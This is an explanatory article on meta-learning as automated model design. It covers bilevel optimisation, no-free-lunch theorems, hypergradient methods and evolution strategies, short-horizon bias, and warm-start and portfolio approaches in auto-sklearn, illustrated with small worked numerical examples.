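# Meta-learning as automated model design: learning preprocessing, architecture, hyperparameters and loss functions from many tasks

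## What does it mean to learn a design choice instead of making it?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses experience with many tasks to improve how it learns the next one. In ordinary machine learning, a program fits a model to data by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions match the examples. People decide nearly everything else in advance. In meta-learning, a second learning process makes some of those decisions by trying out options on many datasets and keeping the ones that lead to good models.

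Suppose an engineer at a water company has a table of 2,000 pump records and wants to predict which pumps will fail within a month. She has many design choices to make. Some sensor readings are missing, so she can drop those rows or fill the gaps with an average, which is part of preprocessing. She has to pick a kind of model and, if she picks a neural network, decide its architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. She also sets the hyperparameters, which stay fixed during training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) or the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages the model from fitting every quirk of the data). She needs a loss function, a formula that summarises the model's mistakes as a single number that training tries to reduce. Here a missed failure should probably count for more than a false alarm. She needs an update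 rule, which determines how the weights change in response to the loss. She also has to choose the starting weights, which can be random or taken from a model of other pumps. The full chain from raw table to prediction, including any combining of several models at the end (ensembling), is called the pipeline.

Even design choices that look like formalities affect the trained model. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, trained identical small networks on one simple regression problem with five standard loss functions and got a different final model from each. Every design choice carries an assumption about the data, called an inductive bias. The architecture limits which models training can reach, while the loss and the update rule influence which of those models it ends up with. Engineers mostly make these choices by habit and by trial and error, and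 they start again with each new dataset.

### Two loops

The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the idea of learning design choices. A task is a dataset together with an objective for the model, such as predicting failures at one pumping station. The task distribution is the family that tasks come from, such as all the stations the company runs. The inner loop is ordinary training of one model on one task. The outer loop changes how the inner loop learns and evaluates each change by the results over many tasks. The design choices that the outer loop sets are called meta-parameters.

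Each task has a support set, which the model learns from, and a query set, which the outer loop uses to score it. Without this split, the outer loop would favour settings that let a model memorise its training examples, because memorising them gives a perfect score even if the model does badly on new ones. Researchers describe tasks with tiny support sets by the size of those sets. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled support examples of each, so a 5-way 1-shot task has five labelled support examples in all.

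Hospedales and colleagues write the whole arrangement as one minimisation inside another:

$$\omega^{*}=\arg\min_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}^{meta}\big(\theta^{*(i)}(\omega),\ \omega,\ \mathcal{D}^{val\,(i)}_{source}\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*(i)}(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}^{task}\big(\theta,\ \omega,\ \mathcal{D}^{train\,(i)}_{source}\big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\omega$ for the meta-parameters. There are $M$ source tasks, and task $i$ has a support set $\mathcal{D}^{train\,(i)}_{source}$ and a query set $\mathcal{D}^{val\,(i)}_{source}$. "Arg min" means "the value that makes what follows as small as possible". The lower line describes ordinary training on task $i$, where $\theta^{*(i)}(\omega)$ is the set of weights that minimises the training loss $\mathcal{L}^{task}$ on the support set, with the design choices fixed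 at $\omega$. These weights are written as a function of $\omega$ because a different design would have produced a different trained model. The upper line defines the learned design, $\omega^{*}$, as the value of $\omega$ that minimises the total outer loss $\mathcal{L}^{meta}$ when each trained model is evaluated on its task's query set.

The inner loop must treat $\omega$ as fixed. If it could also adjust the regularisation strength, for instance, it would set the penalty to zero, because that always lowers the error on the support set. The outer loss can differ from the inner one, measuring how fast a model learns or how well it handles noisy inputs instead of accuracy.

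Almost anything on the engineer's list can be $\omega$. Hospedales and colleagues catalogue work on learning starting weights, update rules, losses, architectures, regularisation strengths, ways of generating extra training data, and even the training examples themselves. Meta-training finds $\omega^{*}$. Meta-testing then keeps $\omega^{*}$ fixed and runs the inner loop on tasks that meta-training did not use.

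The formula also applies to a single dataset, which can be split in several ways, with each split treated as an episode. It fits less well for networks that have no inner minimisation and instead produce a predictor, or the predictions themselves, from a support set in one pass. In-context learning, in which a network adapts by reading labelled examples as input while its weights stay fixed, works this way. Hospedales and colleagues acknowledge that the two-level picture is arguably accurate only for methods that optimise in the inner loop, though it still helps in visualising the others.

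### A worked example

A model with a single weight is enough to show the mechanism. Each task is to estimate an unknown number $\theta$, such as the true wear of the pumps at one station. Across stations, $\theta$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. At each station the engineer gets two gauge readings, each equal to $\theta$ plus independent noise of variance 4.

The obvious estimate is the average of the two readings, $\bar{y}$. Averaging halves the noise variance from 4 to 2, so the expected squared error of $\bar{y}$ is 2.

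Now consider a rule that starts from some default value $m$ and moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards the average:

$$\text{estimate}=m+w(\bar{y}-m)$$

With $w=1$ this is the plain average, and with $w=0$ it ignores the readings and always answers $m$. Suppose for the moment that $m$ equals $\mu$. The estimate can then go wrong in two ways. It stops short of a station that really is unusual, which contributes $(1-w)^2\times 1$ to the expected squared error, and it follows the gauge's noise, which contributes $w^2\times 2$. The total is

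$$(1-w)^2+2w^2=1-2w+3w^2$$

which is smallest at $w=1/3$, where it equals 2/3. So the best rule of this form is to move one third of the way from $\mu$ to the average, and it cuts the error to a third of what the plain average gives, from the same two readings. (Even throwing the readings away and always answering $\mu$ has an error of 1, half that of the plain average.)

This fits the two-level objective exactly. Suppose the inner loop minimises the sum of the squared distances from its estimate to the two readings, plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the estimate to $m$. Its solution is then the rule above with $w=2/(2+\lambda)$, so $w=1/3$ corresponds to $\lambda=4$. The meta-parameters are the default value $m$ and the regularisation strength $\lambda$, which an engineer would normally set by hand.

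Nobody ever observes the true $\theta$ of any station, but $m$ and $w$ can still be learned from experience if each source task has a third reading to use as the query set. The noise in that reading adds 4 to the expected score of every rule without changing their ranking: the plain average scores 6 and the one-third rule about 4.67. Over enough stations, an outer loop that compares values of $m$ and $w$ by their query scores will settle close to $\mu$ and 1/3. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage and usually derive it from a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the groups in a dataset share a prior that is estimated from the data. Hospedales and colleagues recommend such models as a way of understanding meta-learning generally.

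The number of tasks matters a good deal. Here $w$ stays at 1/3, and $m$ is the mean of the averages from $M$ earlier stations. Those averages have variance 3 around $\mu$ (1 from real differences between stations and 2 from noise), so $m$ has variance $3/M$ around $\mu$, and the expected error on a new station is $2/3+4/(3M)$. With one earlier station the error is 2, no better than the plain average. It falls to 0.80 with ten stations and 0.68 with a hundred.

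Learning a design from too few tasks can also be worse than not learning one at all. Suppose the company has records from only three stations, whose true values all happen to lie close to $\mu+1.5$. The best design for those three is to ignore the gauge and always answer $\mu+1.5$. On new stations from the same family, that design has an expected squared error of $1+1.5^2=3.25$, well above the plain average's 2. Extra readings from the same three stations would not help, because they would lead to the same design. This is meta-overfitting, the learning of design choices that suit the source tasks but fail on new ones. Hospedales and colleagues call it relatively common, especially when source tasks are few, and describe it as a bias that ties the model too tightly to the solutions of the source tasks.

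### Why no design is best for everything

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out finding the best design once and using it on every dataset, at least if "every dataset" means every conceivable one.

For example, suppose three inputs, A, B and C, each have a yes-or-no label, and the training data includes the labels of only A and B. Whatever those labels are, C could still be yes or no, and an algorithm's guess is right in exactly one of those two cases. Averaged over all eight possible labellings, every algorithm is therefore right about C half the time, including one that guesses at random and one that always picks the label that seems less sensible.

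David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product, a measure of how well two lists of numbers line up. Both lists have one entry for every possible target function, meaning every complete assignment of right answers to inputs. One list describes how probable each target function is given the data, and the other describes the algorithm. The better the lists line up, the better the algorithm performs. If all target functions are equally probable, then under some conditions on the loss, no algorithm's list lines up better than another's, and all algorithms perform equally well on inputs outside the training set.

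Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems also apply to choosing an algorithm by cross-validation, the standard way of choosing hyperparameters. Wolpert imagines a scientist who holds back part of the data, tests several favourite algorithms on it and uses the one that does best. A rival runs the same test but uses the one that does worst. Each procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorems apply to both, and the rival does just as well when averaged over all targets.

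Nobody works on all possible targets. Nearly all possible labellings of a large set of inputs are patternless noise, but the tasks people use computers for have patterns. Raymond points to the regularities behind vision, the structure that languages share and the laws of physics. In the example with three inputs, suppose C has the same label as A nine times in ten in one family of tasks. The rule "answer as for A" is then right 90% of the time, and someone with records of a few dozen past tasks could discover it. In the opposite family, where C usually differs from A, the same rule is right only 10% of the time. Average accuracy over all possible targets is still the same for every rule, but that doesn't matter to an engineer whose tasks all come from the first family.

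Researchers disagree about what the no-free-lunch theorems imply for ordinary algorithms. In a set of slides, the philosopher Sterkenburg states the core result modestly: for every learning algorithm there is a situation in which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue against the sceptical conclusion that standard methods work only because the universe happens to suit their built-in biases. They argue that many standard algorithms do not have one fixed bias. The user supplies a bias with each application, in the form of a model, and the algorithm's justification is relative to that model. If they are right, practitioners still have to find a good model, and a record of similar tasks is one possible source. Wolpert suggests a similar approach for search algorithms, running them on a sample of real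 problems and then training a model on the results to predict how they compare.

An outer loop is also a learning algorithm, so by the same reasoning no outer loop is best for every task distribution. Meta-learning therefore still rests on an assumption about the tasks. The engineer no longer has to assume that a particular design suits her pumps, but she does have to assume that the next station resembles the earlier ones. Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, make that assumption explicit by drawing all tasks independently from one distribution. Even supposing that distribution perfectly known, they ask under which conditions recommending algorithms from past results can "in some sense" defeat no free lunch.

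### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand concerns choosing among existing algorithms. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, framed this choice as a mapping from measured features of a problem to the algorithm likely to perform best on it. Smith-Miles (2009), in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*, recounts that machine-learning researchers recognised in the early 1990s that a program could learn this mapping from past results. In their version, the features describe a dataset, for example by its row count or class balance, and are called meta-features.

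More radical work tried to learn the learning algorithm itself. In *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, a student thesis in Munich, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The system should also improve how it makes those improvements. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his few experimental results did not demonstrate the self-reference he was after, and that the computers of the day were far too weak for it.

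In experiments on object recognition in the mid-1990s, Sebastian Thrun found that learners that carried over knowledge from earlier tasks generalised more accurately from less data. According to Hospedales and colleagues, Thrun defined a system as learning to learn if its performance on tasks from a given family improves with the number of tasks it has encountered. The one-third rule meets this definition because its error falls from 2 towards 2/3 as the number of stations grows.

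The term "meta-learning" has mixed origins, so its usage varies. Raymond calls it "notoriously difficult to define". Vanschoren's *Meta-Learning* uses it for any systematic use of records of how machine-learning methods performed on past tasks, which includes Rice's problem. Hospedales and colleagues reserve the term for systems that optimise an explicit outer objective end to end. This excludes random search over hyperparameters, although random search would fit their general definition. The broad sense is more useful for asking which decisions a person no longer has to make.

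Meta-learning overlaps with three neighbouring fields. Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one task to help with another, usually by copying weights, without an outer objective that measures how well a model can learn from those weights. Multi-task learning trains on a fixed set of tasks together to do well on those same tasks, whereas meta-learning usually aims to do well on future tasks. AutoML (automated machine learning) aims to automate the machine learning pipeline by any available means, including learning from earlier tasks.

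Clune (2019) makes the largest claim for the idea in *AI-GAs* (AI-generating algorithms). He argues from the history of the field, in which researchers first program a solution by hand, then hand-design some components and let learning combine them, and finally, once there is enough data and computing power, learn the whole solution and get better results. In computer vision, his clearest example, hand-coded systems gave way to learned classifiers that relied on hand-designed detectors of edges and textures, and then, from about 2012, to networks that learned every step from the image up. Clune expects the components of learning systems to follow the same path from hand design to learning. He lists nearly sixty that researchers were designing by hand, including convolution, optimizers, learning-rate schedules and regularisation, and proposes to learn them all through three lines of work: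 learning architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which to learn. He already had some evidence for the first, because automated searches had produced record-setting image classifiers.

Clune's other main argument is that evolution, a simple algorithm, produced human minds, so the approach can work in principle. He grants that evolution took an unfathomable amount of computation. He also writes that he is highly uncertain whether his route or the manual one will reach general AI first, and he allows that people may still have to provide some of the ingredients.

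The historical argument is suggestive, but the analogy is weakened by the difference in what counts as an example. For a vision system, one example is a labelled photograph, and by 2012 a single public collection held more than a million. For an outer loop, one example is a whole episode of training, consisting of a design choice, the model it produced and that model's score. Such an episode takes almost no computation for the one-weight model above, but it can take days for a large neural network, so a search that needs thousands of episodes has to avoid running each one in full.

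## How does a system search for better design choices?

An outer loop can evaluate a design choice only by its effect on trained models. It can run trials and compare their scores, or use the training steps to calculate how a small design change would affect the score. It can also train a network to do the inner loop's work.

A very small problem is enough to compare these methods. A model has one weight, $\theta$, and its loss is $\theta^2$, so the best weight is 0. Training starts at $\theta=1$ and takes one step of gradient descent, which moves the weight against the slope of the loss by the slope times the learning rate $\alpha$. The slope at 1 is 2, so the new weight is $1-2\alpha$ and the new loss is $(1-2\alpha)^2$. A rate of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.8 and a loss of 0.64. The best rate is 0.5, which takes the weight straight to 0. (The same loss serves here for the inner and the outer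 loop. In practice the outer loss would come from a query set.)

### Running trials

Random search draws settings at random, trains a model with each and keeps the best. It needs only a score, so it works for choices that have no gradient, such as the number of layers, and the trials can run in parallel. Ten random values of one setting between 0 and 1 have a 65% chance of including one within 0.05 of the best. But if five settings each need that precision, the chance that ten trials include a good combination is about one in 10,000.

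Bayesian optimisation uses past trials to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the settings and scores already recorded, then uses it to predict the score of any untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. The next trial uses a setting where the prediction is good or the uncertainty is large. Suppose trials at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 have given losses of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.64. The fitted curve will probably dip somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, so a rate in that range is a sensible next trial. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each trial takes hours of training. As a rough guide, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, put the useful range of random search at one to five hyperparameters and write that Bayesian optimisation often breaks down above a hundred.

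Evolution strategies use trials to estimate a slope. They add small random changes $\epsilon$ to the current meta-parameters $\omega$, train with each changed version, and average the changes, weighting each by the loss $L$ that it produced:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N\sigma^{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon^{(i)}\,L(\omega+\epsilon^{(i)})$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials and $\sigma$ is the typical size of a change. Practitioners usually try each change together with its opposite, which makes the estimate much less noisy. If the rate starts at 0.1, raising it by 0.05 gives a loss of 0.49 and lowering it by 0.05 gives 0.81. Dividing the difference of $-0.32$ by the distance of 0.1 gives a slope of $-3.2$, so the outer loop should raise the rate. Each trial changes all the meta-parameters at once, so when there are thousands of them, it takes many trials to separate their effects.

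### Differentiating through training

The chain rule of calculus gives the same slope without any extra trials. The learning rate affects the weight, and the weight affects the loss. After the step, the loss has slope $2\times 0.8=1.6$ with respect to the weight, and the weight falls by 2 for each unit of learning rate. The derivative of the loss with respect to the learning rate is therefore

$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha}=1.6\times(-2)=-3.2$$

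Researchers call such a derivative a hypergradient or meta-gradient. An outer step of size 0.05 raises the rate by $0.05\times 3.2=0.16$, to 0.26, and training again from $\theta=1$ gives a loss of 0.2304. The next two outer steps raise the rate to 0.356 and about 0.414. Each outer step closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5.

Real training takes many steps, and the learning rate affects all of them. Unrolling means treating the whole run as one long formula and differentiating through it. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, write out the recursion for plain gradient descent. If $u_t$ is the derivative of the weights with respect to the learning rate after $t$ steps, then

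$$u_t=u_{t-1}-g_t-\alpha H_t u_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient that step $t$ uses and $H_t$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The middle term is the direct effect of a larger step. The last term appears because earlier changes to the weights also change the slope at the current step. In the example the curvature is 2, and a second step at a rate of 0.1 gives $u_2=-2-1.6+0.4=-3.2$ (the match with the earlier number is a coincidence).

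Carrying $u_t$ along during training is called forward-mode differentiation. It needs little memory, but it has to carry a separate derivative for every meta-parameter. Reverse mode, the usual method for training neural networks, runs the whole calculation first and then works backwards through the saved intermediate results. One backward sweep gives the derivatives for millions of meta-parameters, but storing the intermediate results takes more memory.

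Implicit differentiation avoids the history of the run altogether. At the end of successful training, the slope of the inner loss is zero. A small change in $\omega$ makes it slightly different from zero, and the weights have to shift until it is zero again. How far they shift depends on the curvature:

$$\frac{\partial\theta^{*}}{\partial\omega}=-\left[\frac{\partial^{2}\mathcal{L}^{task}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^{T}}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^{2}\mathcal{L}^{task}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\omega^{T}}$$

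In the pump example, suppose the default value is 0, the average reading is 3 and the regularisation strength $\lambda$ is 4, so that the estimate is 1. The curvature of the inner loss is 12, and its slope changes by 2 for each unit of $\lambda$, so the estimate moves by $-2/12=-1/6$ per unit. If the query reading is 2, the squared error has slope $-2$ with respect to the estimate, and the hypergradient is $(-2)\times(-1/6)=1/3$. This is positive, so a smaller $\lambda$ would have been better for this station. The outer loop would average these hypergradients over many stations.

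For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, making it far too large to invert. Lorraine and colleagues replace the inverse with the first terms of a series that needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute without building the matrix. For the curvature of 12, the series is $0.05\times(1+0.4+0.16+\dots)$, where 0.05 is a scaling factor and 0.4 is $1-0.05\times 12$. The full series adds up to $1/12$, or about 0.083, and the first three terms give 0.078. With a scaling factor of 0.2, the terms would grow instead of shrinking, which is why *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) warns that this factor needs careful setting.

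Unrolling infinitely many training steps gives exactly the same gradient as implicit differentiation if training starts at the optimum and its steps shrink any disturbance. Implicit differentiation needs memory only for the weights and the meta-parameters, however long the run. But it is hard to apply to a meta-parameter that leaves the inner loss unchanged, which limits its use for learned optimizers. In the example with $\theta^2$, the best weight is 0 whatever the learning rate, so implicit differentiation gives a derivative of zero.

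Lorraine and colleagues tested their method, implicit differentiation, on a small language model with seven regularisation settings. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Random search reached 81.5 and Bayesian optimisation 69.3, each in about 100,000 seconds, while implicit differentiation reached 66.4 in 18,500 seconds. Some of this advantage came from better starting values, which scored 71.9 without any tuning. Tuning 1.7 million separate settings instead of seven improved the result only to 66.1.

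Having so many meta-parameters also makes meta-overfitting easy. In another test, the same researchers gave every weight of an image classifier its own regularisation strength, more than 50 million of them, and tuned these strengths on 50 validation images. The classifier got all 50 right but did much worse on new images.

### What goes wrong over long training runs

Memory is the most immediate obstacle to unrolling. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that differentiating naively through even a toy run on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would require storing terabytes of data. *OnlineCache* (2026), a method for speeding up image generators, trains by differentiating through one step at a time, because unrolling just 30 steps of a large generator takes more than 400 gigabytes.

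Checkpointing reduces storage by saving only some of the states and recomputing the others when the backward sweep reaches them. Engstrom and colleagues apply it recursively in their REPLAY algorithm. For a run of about 1,000 steps, REPLAY can keep on the order of 20 states in memory instead of all of them, but it needs about eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

Even an exact hypergradient can be useless. In the small example, every training step multiplies the weight by $1-2\alpha$. After 100 steps at a rate of 0.1, the loss is practically zero and its derivative with respect to the rate is about $-2\times10^{-17}$, too small to guide the outer loop. At a rate of 1.1, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the derivative is about $2\times10^{18}$. Large networks can show both behaviors at once, in different directions. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters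 (BOTH)* (2026) compares unrolled hypergradients with the true ones on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The two agree well at first, but as the number of steps grows, the unrolled estimates worsen until they are several orders of magnitude too large.

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the hypergradients were often infinite. They adjusted the inner loop so that small design changes had smoother effects, for example by widening the network, scaling down its final output, and moving its normalisation layers. This reduced accuracy slightly. They then used hypergradients to find a learning-rate schedule for an image classifier that was about as good as the one from a grid search. The method did much better at choosing training data, which involves far too many options for a grid search.

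Many researchers avoid long runs by scoring a design after a short period of training, but Wu and colleagues found that this changes which design looks best. Training steps are noisy because each one uses a small random batch of examples. The loss usually curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, and the noise makes the weights jump back and forth across the steep directions. Lowering the learning rate quickly reduces these jumps and therefore the loss, but it also slows progress along the gentle directions, where most of the later improvement would come from. An outer loop that scores learning rates after only a few steps will therefore favor one that is too low, a problem Wu and colleagues call short-horizon bias.

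One experiment compared ways of setting the learning rate and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) on a noisy artificial loss with 1,000 weights. A schedule optimised for the loss after 250 steps ended at a loss of 4.25. The best fixed settings ended at 42.19, and a schedule that always made the best choice for the next step ended at 63.86, so looking only one step ahead was worse than keeping the settings fixed. Without noise, the one-step schedule was as good as the long-term one.

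The bias also appeared in a small network for recognising digits. Wu and colleagues tuned its learning-rate schedule for runs of between 100 and 20,000 steps, then trained with each schedule for 20,000. The schedule tuned for 100 steps left a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned for the full run, although the gap in classification errors was smaller. The size of the problem depends on the task. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021), differentiating through the full run helped substantially on small tabular datasets but made much less difference on images of clothing. A short horizon is appropriate when a model will take only a few steps on each new task, as in few-shot learning.

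### Making long runs manageable

Persistent evolution strategies correct the bias while still updating the design after every short stretch of training. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) builds on the ordinary short-stretch method, which starts several copies of a model from the same weights, trains each for a few steps with slightly different meta-parameters, and compares their losses. The ordinary method then discards the copies, so it misses any effect that would have appeared later.

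In the persistent version, each copy continues from its own weights and gets a new random change to its meta-parameters in every stretch. The algorithm keeps a running total of each copy's changes, and the slope estimate multiplies each loss by this total instead of by the latest change alone. If a higher learning rate in the first stretch lowers the loss only in the fifth, the estimate still reflects that. The random changes also smooth the jagged outer loss, which helps with exploding gradients. The outer loss can be something with no usable slope, such as classification accuracy.

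In a test with a digit classifier and runs of 5,000 steps, the persistent version found a good learning-rate schedule with stretches of only 10 or 100 steps, while the ordinary short-stretch version settled on a poor one. The persistent version also tuned 29 hyperparameters of another network, including layer sizes, reaching a lower loss than random search with less computation. However, its gradient estimates are noisy, and the noise can grow with the number of stretches. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) reduced the noise by giving each copy one random change and keeping it for the whole run. The 2021 method is still in use. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) used it to train a learned optimizer in stretches of 50 steps within runs of up to 2,000.

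Mixed-mode differentiation reduces the memory needed to compute hypergradients. A hypergradient is a gradient of a gradient, and standard software uses reverse mode for both, so it also has to save the intermediate results of the inner backward sweep. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) use the symmetry of the Hessian, which means that multiplying it by a vector from the left or the right gives the same numbers. They can therefore compute the product in forward mode on top of the inner reverse sweep, which avoids saving many of those intermediate results and still gives the exact hypergradient.

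They tried 135 combinations of model size, batch size, text length and number of inner steps on each of three meta-learning problems. In 80% of the cases, the working memory for a single inner step fell by about three quarters, and the median time saving was 12%. For language models of up to 16 billion parameters, the working memory fell by about 90% on graphics processors and 96% on Google's own chips. These figures leave out the saved weights, which still take up more memory with every inner step, and the main benchmarks unrolled only two to eight steps. An exact gradient can also still explode, or be computed over too short a run. The saving is still useful at scale. For example, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) combined mixed-mode differentiation with recursive checkpointing to learn a reinforcement-learning rule from a large population of agents.

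### Replacing the inner loop with one pass

A network can also learn to do the inner loop's work directly. In a linear regression example from Hospedales and colleagues, a network $g_\omega$ takes an entire support set and outputs the weights of a regression model. Meta-training adjusts $\omega$ so that those weights predict the query examples well. For the pumps, such a network would take two gauge readings and output an estimate. After training on enough stations, it should come close to the one-third rule without being given that rule. The output could also be a setting, such as a regularisation strength, or the predictions themselves, as in tabular foundation models.

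The outer loop remains, but it is now ordinary network training, with no long inner run to unroll. Each new task then requires one pass through the network. Researchers call this approach amortised because most of the computation happens in advance, during meta-training. It needs many training tasks, and if a new dataset differs from them, there is no inner optimisation to correct a poor answer.

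### Which method works best?

Researchers usually compare a learned algorithm with hand-designed ones, but seldom compare different methods of learning it. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared such methods for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. They learned replacements for several parts of the training process: a penalty on large changes in the agent's behaviour, a complete update rule, and optimizers with few or many inputs.

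They started with black-box learning, which represents the algorithm as a neural network and trains it by evolution strategies or, for the complete update rule, by hypergradients. They then tried distillation, training a new network or fitting a short formula to imitate the first network's outputs on synthetic inputs. Separately, they had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, propose algorithms as code, starting from a known one and revising it based on how each attempt performed. Most of the meta-training used a simulated four-legged robot or a set of simplified Atari games, and the tests included environments outside the training set.

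No method won throughout. For the penalty, the language model's proposals did worst in the training environments and best in new ones, probably because they stayed close to the standard hand-designed formula. For the optimizer with few inputs, they did best in both. But for a non-recurrent version of the optimizer with many inputs, the language model and the short formulas failed badly, and many of the proposed programs produced errors. Distilling a network into another of the same size sometimes improved its results in new environments at little cost, though it failed for a recurrent optimizer, which carries a memory from step to step over a whole training run. Goldie and colleagues summarise the trade-offs like this:

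| Method | Environment samples | Training time | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distillation, same size | No extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distillation, smaller network | No extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Distillation into a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposals | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

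They recommend language models for algorithms with a few understandable inputs and a good known starting point, and black-box learning for those with many inputs. The evidence is fairly weak, because they ran meta-training only once for each algorithm. The language model's optimizers also had a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment, which makes their good results less surprising. The language model they tested, o3-mini, failed with many inputs, but newer ones may not, since it dates from early 2025 and current models write much better code.

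## Can experience with old datasets choose the preprocessing, algorithm and hyperparameters for a new one?

A search that starts from scratch ignores existing experience with other datasets. OpenML is a public repository where researchers share datasets and the results of models tried on them. In *PIPES*, Maia, de Amorim and colleagues (2025) found more than 6.7 million classification experiments on OpenML that used scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. An engineer with a new table of pump records could use such results to narrow her choices before training any models.

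### Starting from similar datasets

In the classic method, a program computes meta-features, such as the number of rows, for each past dataset, then runs a long search on each one and stores the best pipeline it finds. It does this only once. When a new dataset arrives, the program computes the same meta-features, finds the past datasets with the closest values, and tries their stored pipelines first. An ordinary search then continues from those results, which is why researchers call this a warm start.

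Suppose the pump table has values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 for three meta-features, each scaled from 0 to 1. One past dataset has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and another has 0.3, 0.9 and 0. Adding up the absolute differences gives a distance of 0.2 to the first and 1.0 to the second, so the search begins with the first dataset's pipeline. The recipe assumes that similar pipelines work well on datasets with similar meta-features.

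The best-known example is auto-sklearn, which Feurer, Klein and colleagues presented in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* in 2015. It chooses among 15 classification algorithms and 14 ways of transforming or selecting columns, and also handles missing values, encoding, scaling and class balance. Together these components have 110 hyperparameters. To give it experience, the researchers ran Bayesian optimisation for 24 hours on each of 140 OpenML datasets. For a new dataset, auto-sklearn computes 38 meta-features and starts with the pipelines found for the 25 nearest datasets.

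They tested it on each of the 140 datasets in turn, using experience from only the other 139 and allowing an hour per run. The version with a warm start was well ahead from the first pipeline it tried. Its lead was largest at the beginning, and on some datasets the version without a warm start later caught up. Experience therefore helped mainly by providing a reasonable pipeline quickly, which still had to be fine-tuned by searching on the new dataset.

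### Replacing similarity with a fixed portfolio

Five years later, the successor system dropped the search for similar datasets. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2020) give several reasons in *Auto-Sklearn 2.0*. Meta-features take time to compute, and auto-sklearn had failed one track of a competition because computing them exceeded the time limit. Many meta-features are undefined for missing values or categorical columns. It was also unclear which ones mattered for which problem, and nothing stopped similar datasets from contributing nearly identical pipelines.

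The new system instead tries the same list of pipelines, called a portfolio, on every dataset. To build it, the researchers ran a search on each of 208 past datasets, collected the best pipelines, and tested every one of them on every dataset. An algorithm then adds pipelines to the portfolio one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the average error when each dataset can use its best pipeline in the portfolio. Here is a small example with invented errors:

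| Pipeline | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

Pipeline A has the lowest average error, so it is added first. B is nearly as good, but adding it would change nothing because A does at least as well on every dataset. C has the worst average, but it solves dataset 4, and a portfolio of A and C has an average error of only 0.125. Finding the best portfolio of a given size is too slow in general. Adding pipelines one at a time closes at least 63% of the gap between the worst possible score and the best portfolio's score on the datasets used to build the portfolio.

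Feurer and colleagues used a portfolio of 32 pipelines and tested three ways of starting the search on 39 other datasets. The scores below are normalised errors (lower is better) from the simplest set-up, which used a single held-out validation set.

| Start of the search | After 10 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 5.98 | 3.84 |
| Pipelines from the nearest datasets | 5.29 | 3.98 |
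| Fixed portfolio | 3.70 | 3.08 |

They repeated the comparison with seven other ways of evaluating pipelines. The portfolio beat a search from scratch in every case at both time limits, and the nearest-dataset method did so in all but the one case shown in the table.

Trying a varied set of pipelines gives a better start than choosing them by the new dataset's meta-features, because the trials show directly whether, say, a linear or a tree-based model suits the pump table. Meta-features give only indirect clues. The variety also protects against a bad guess and gives Bayesian optimisation a wider range of results to learn from.

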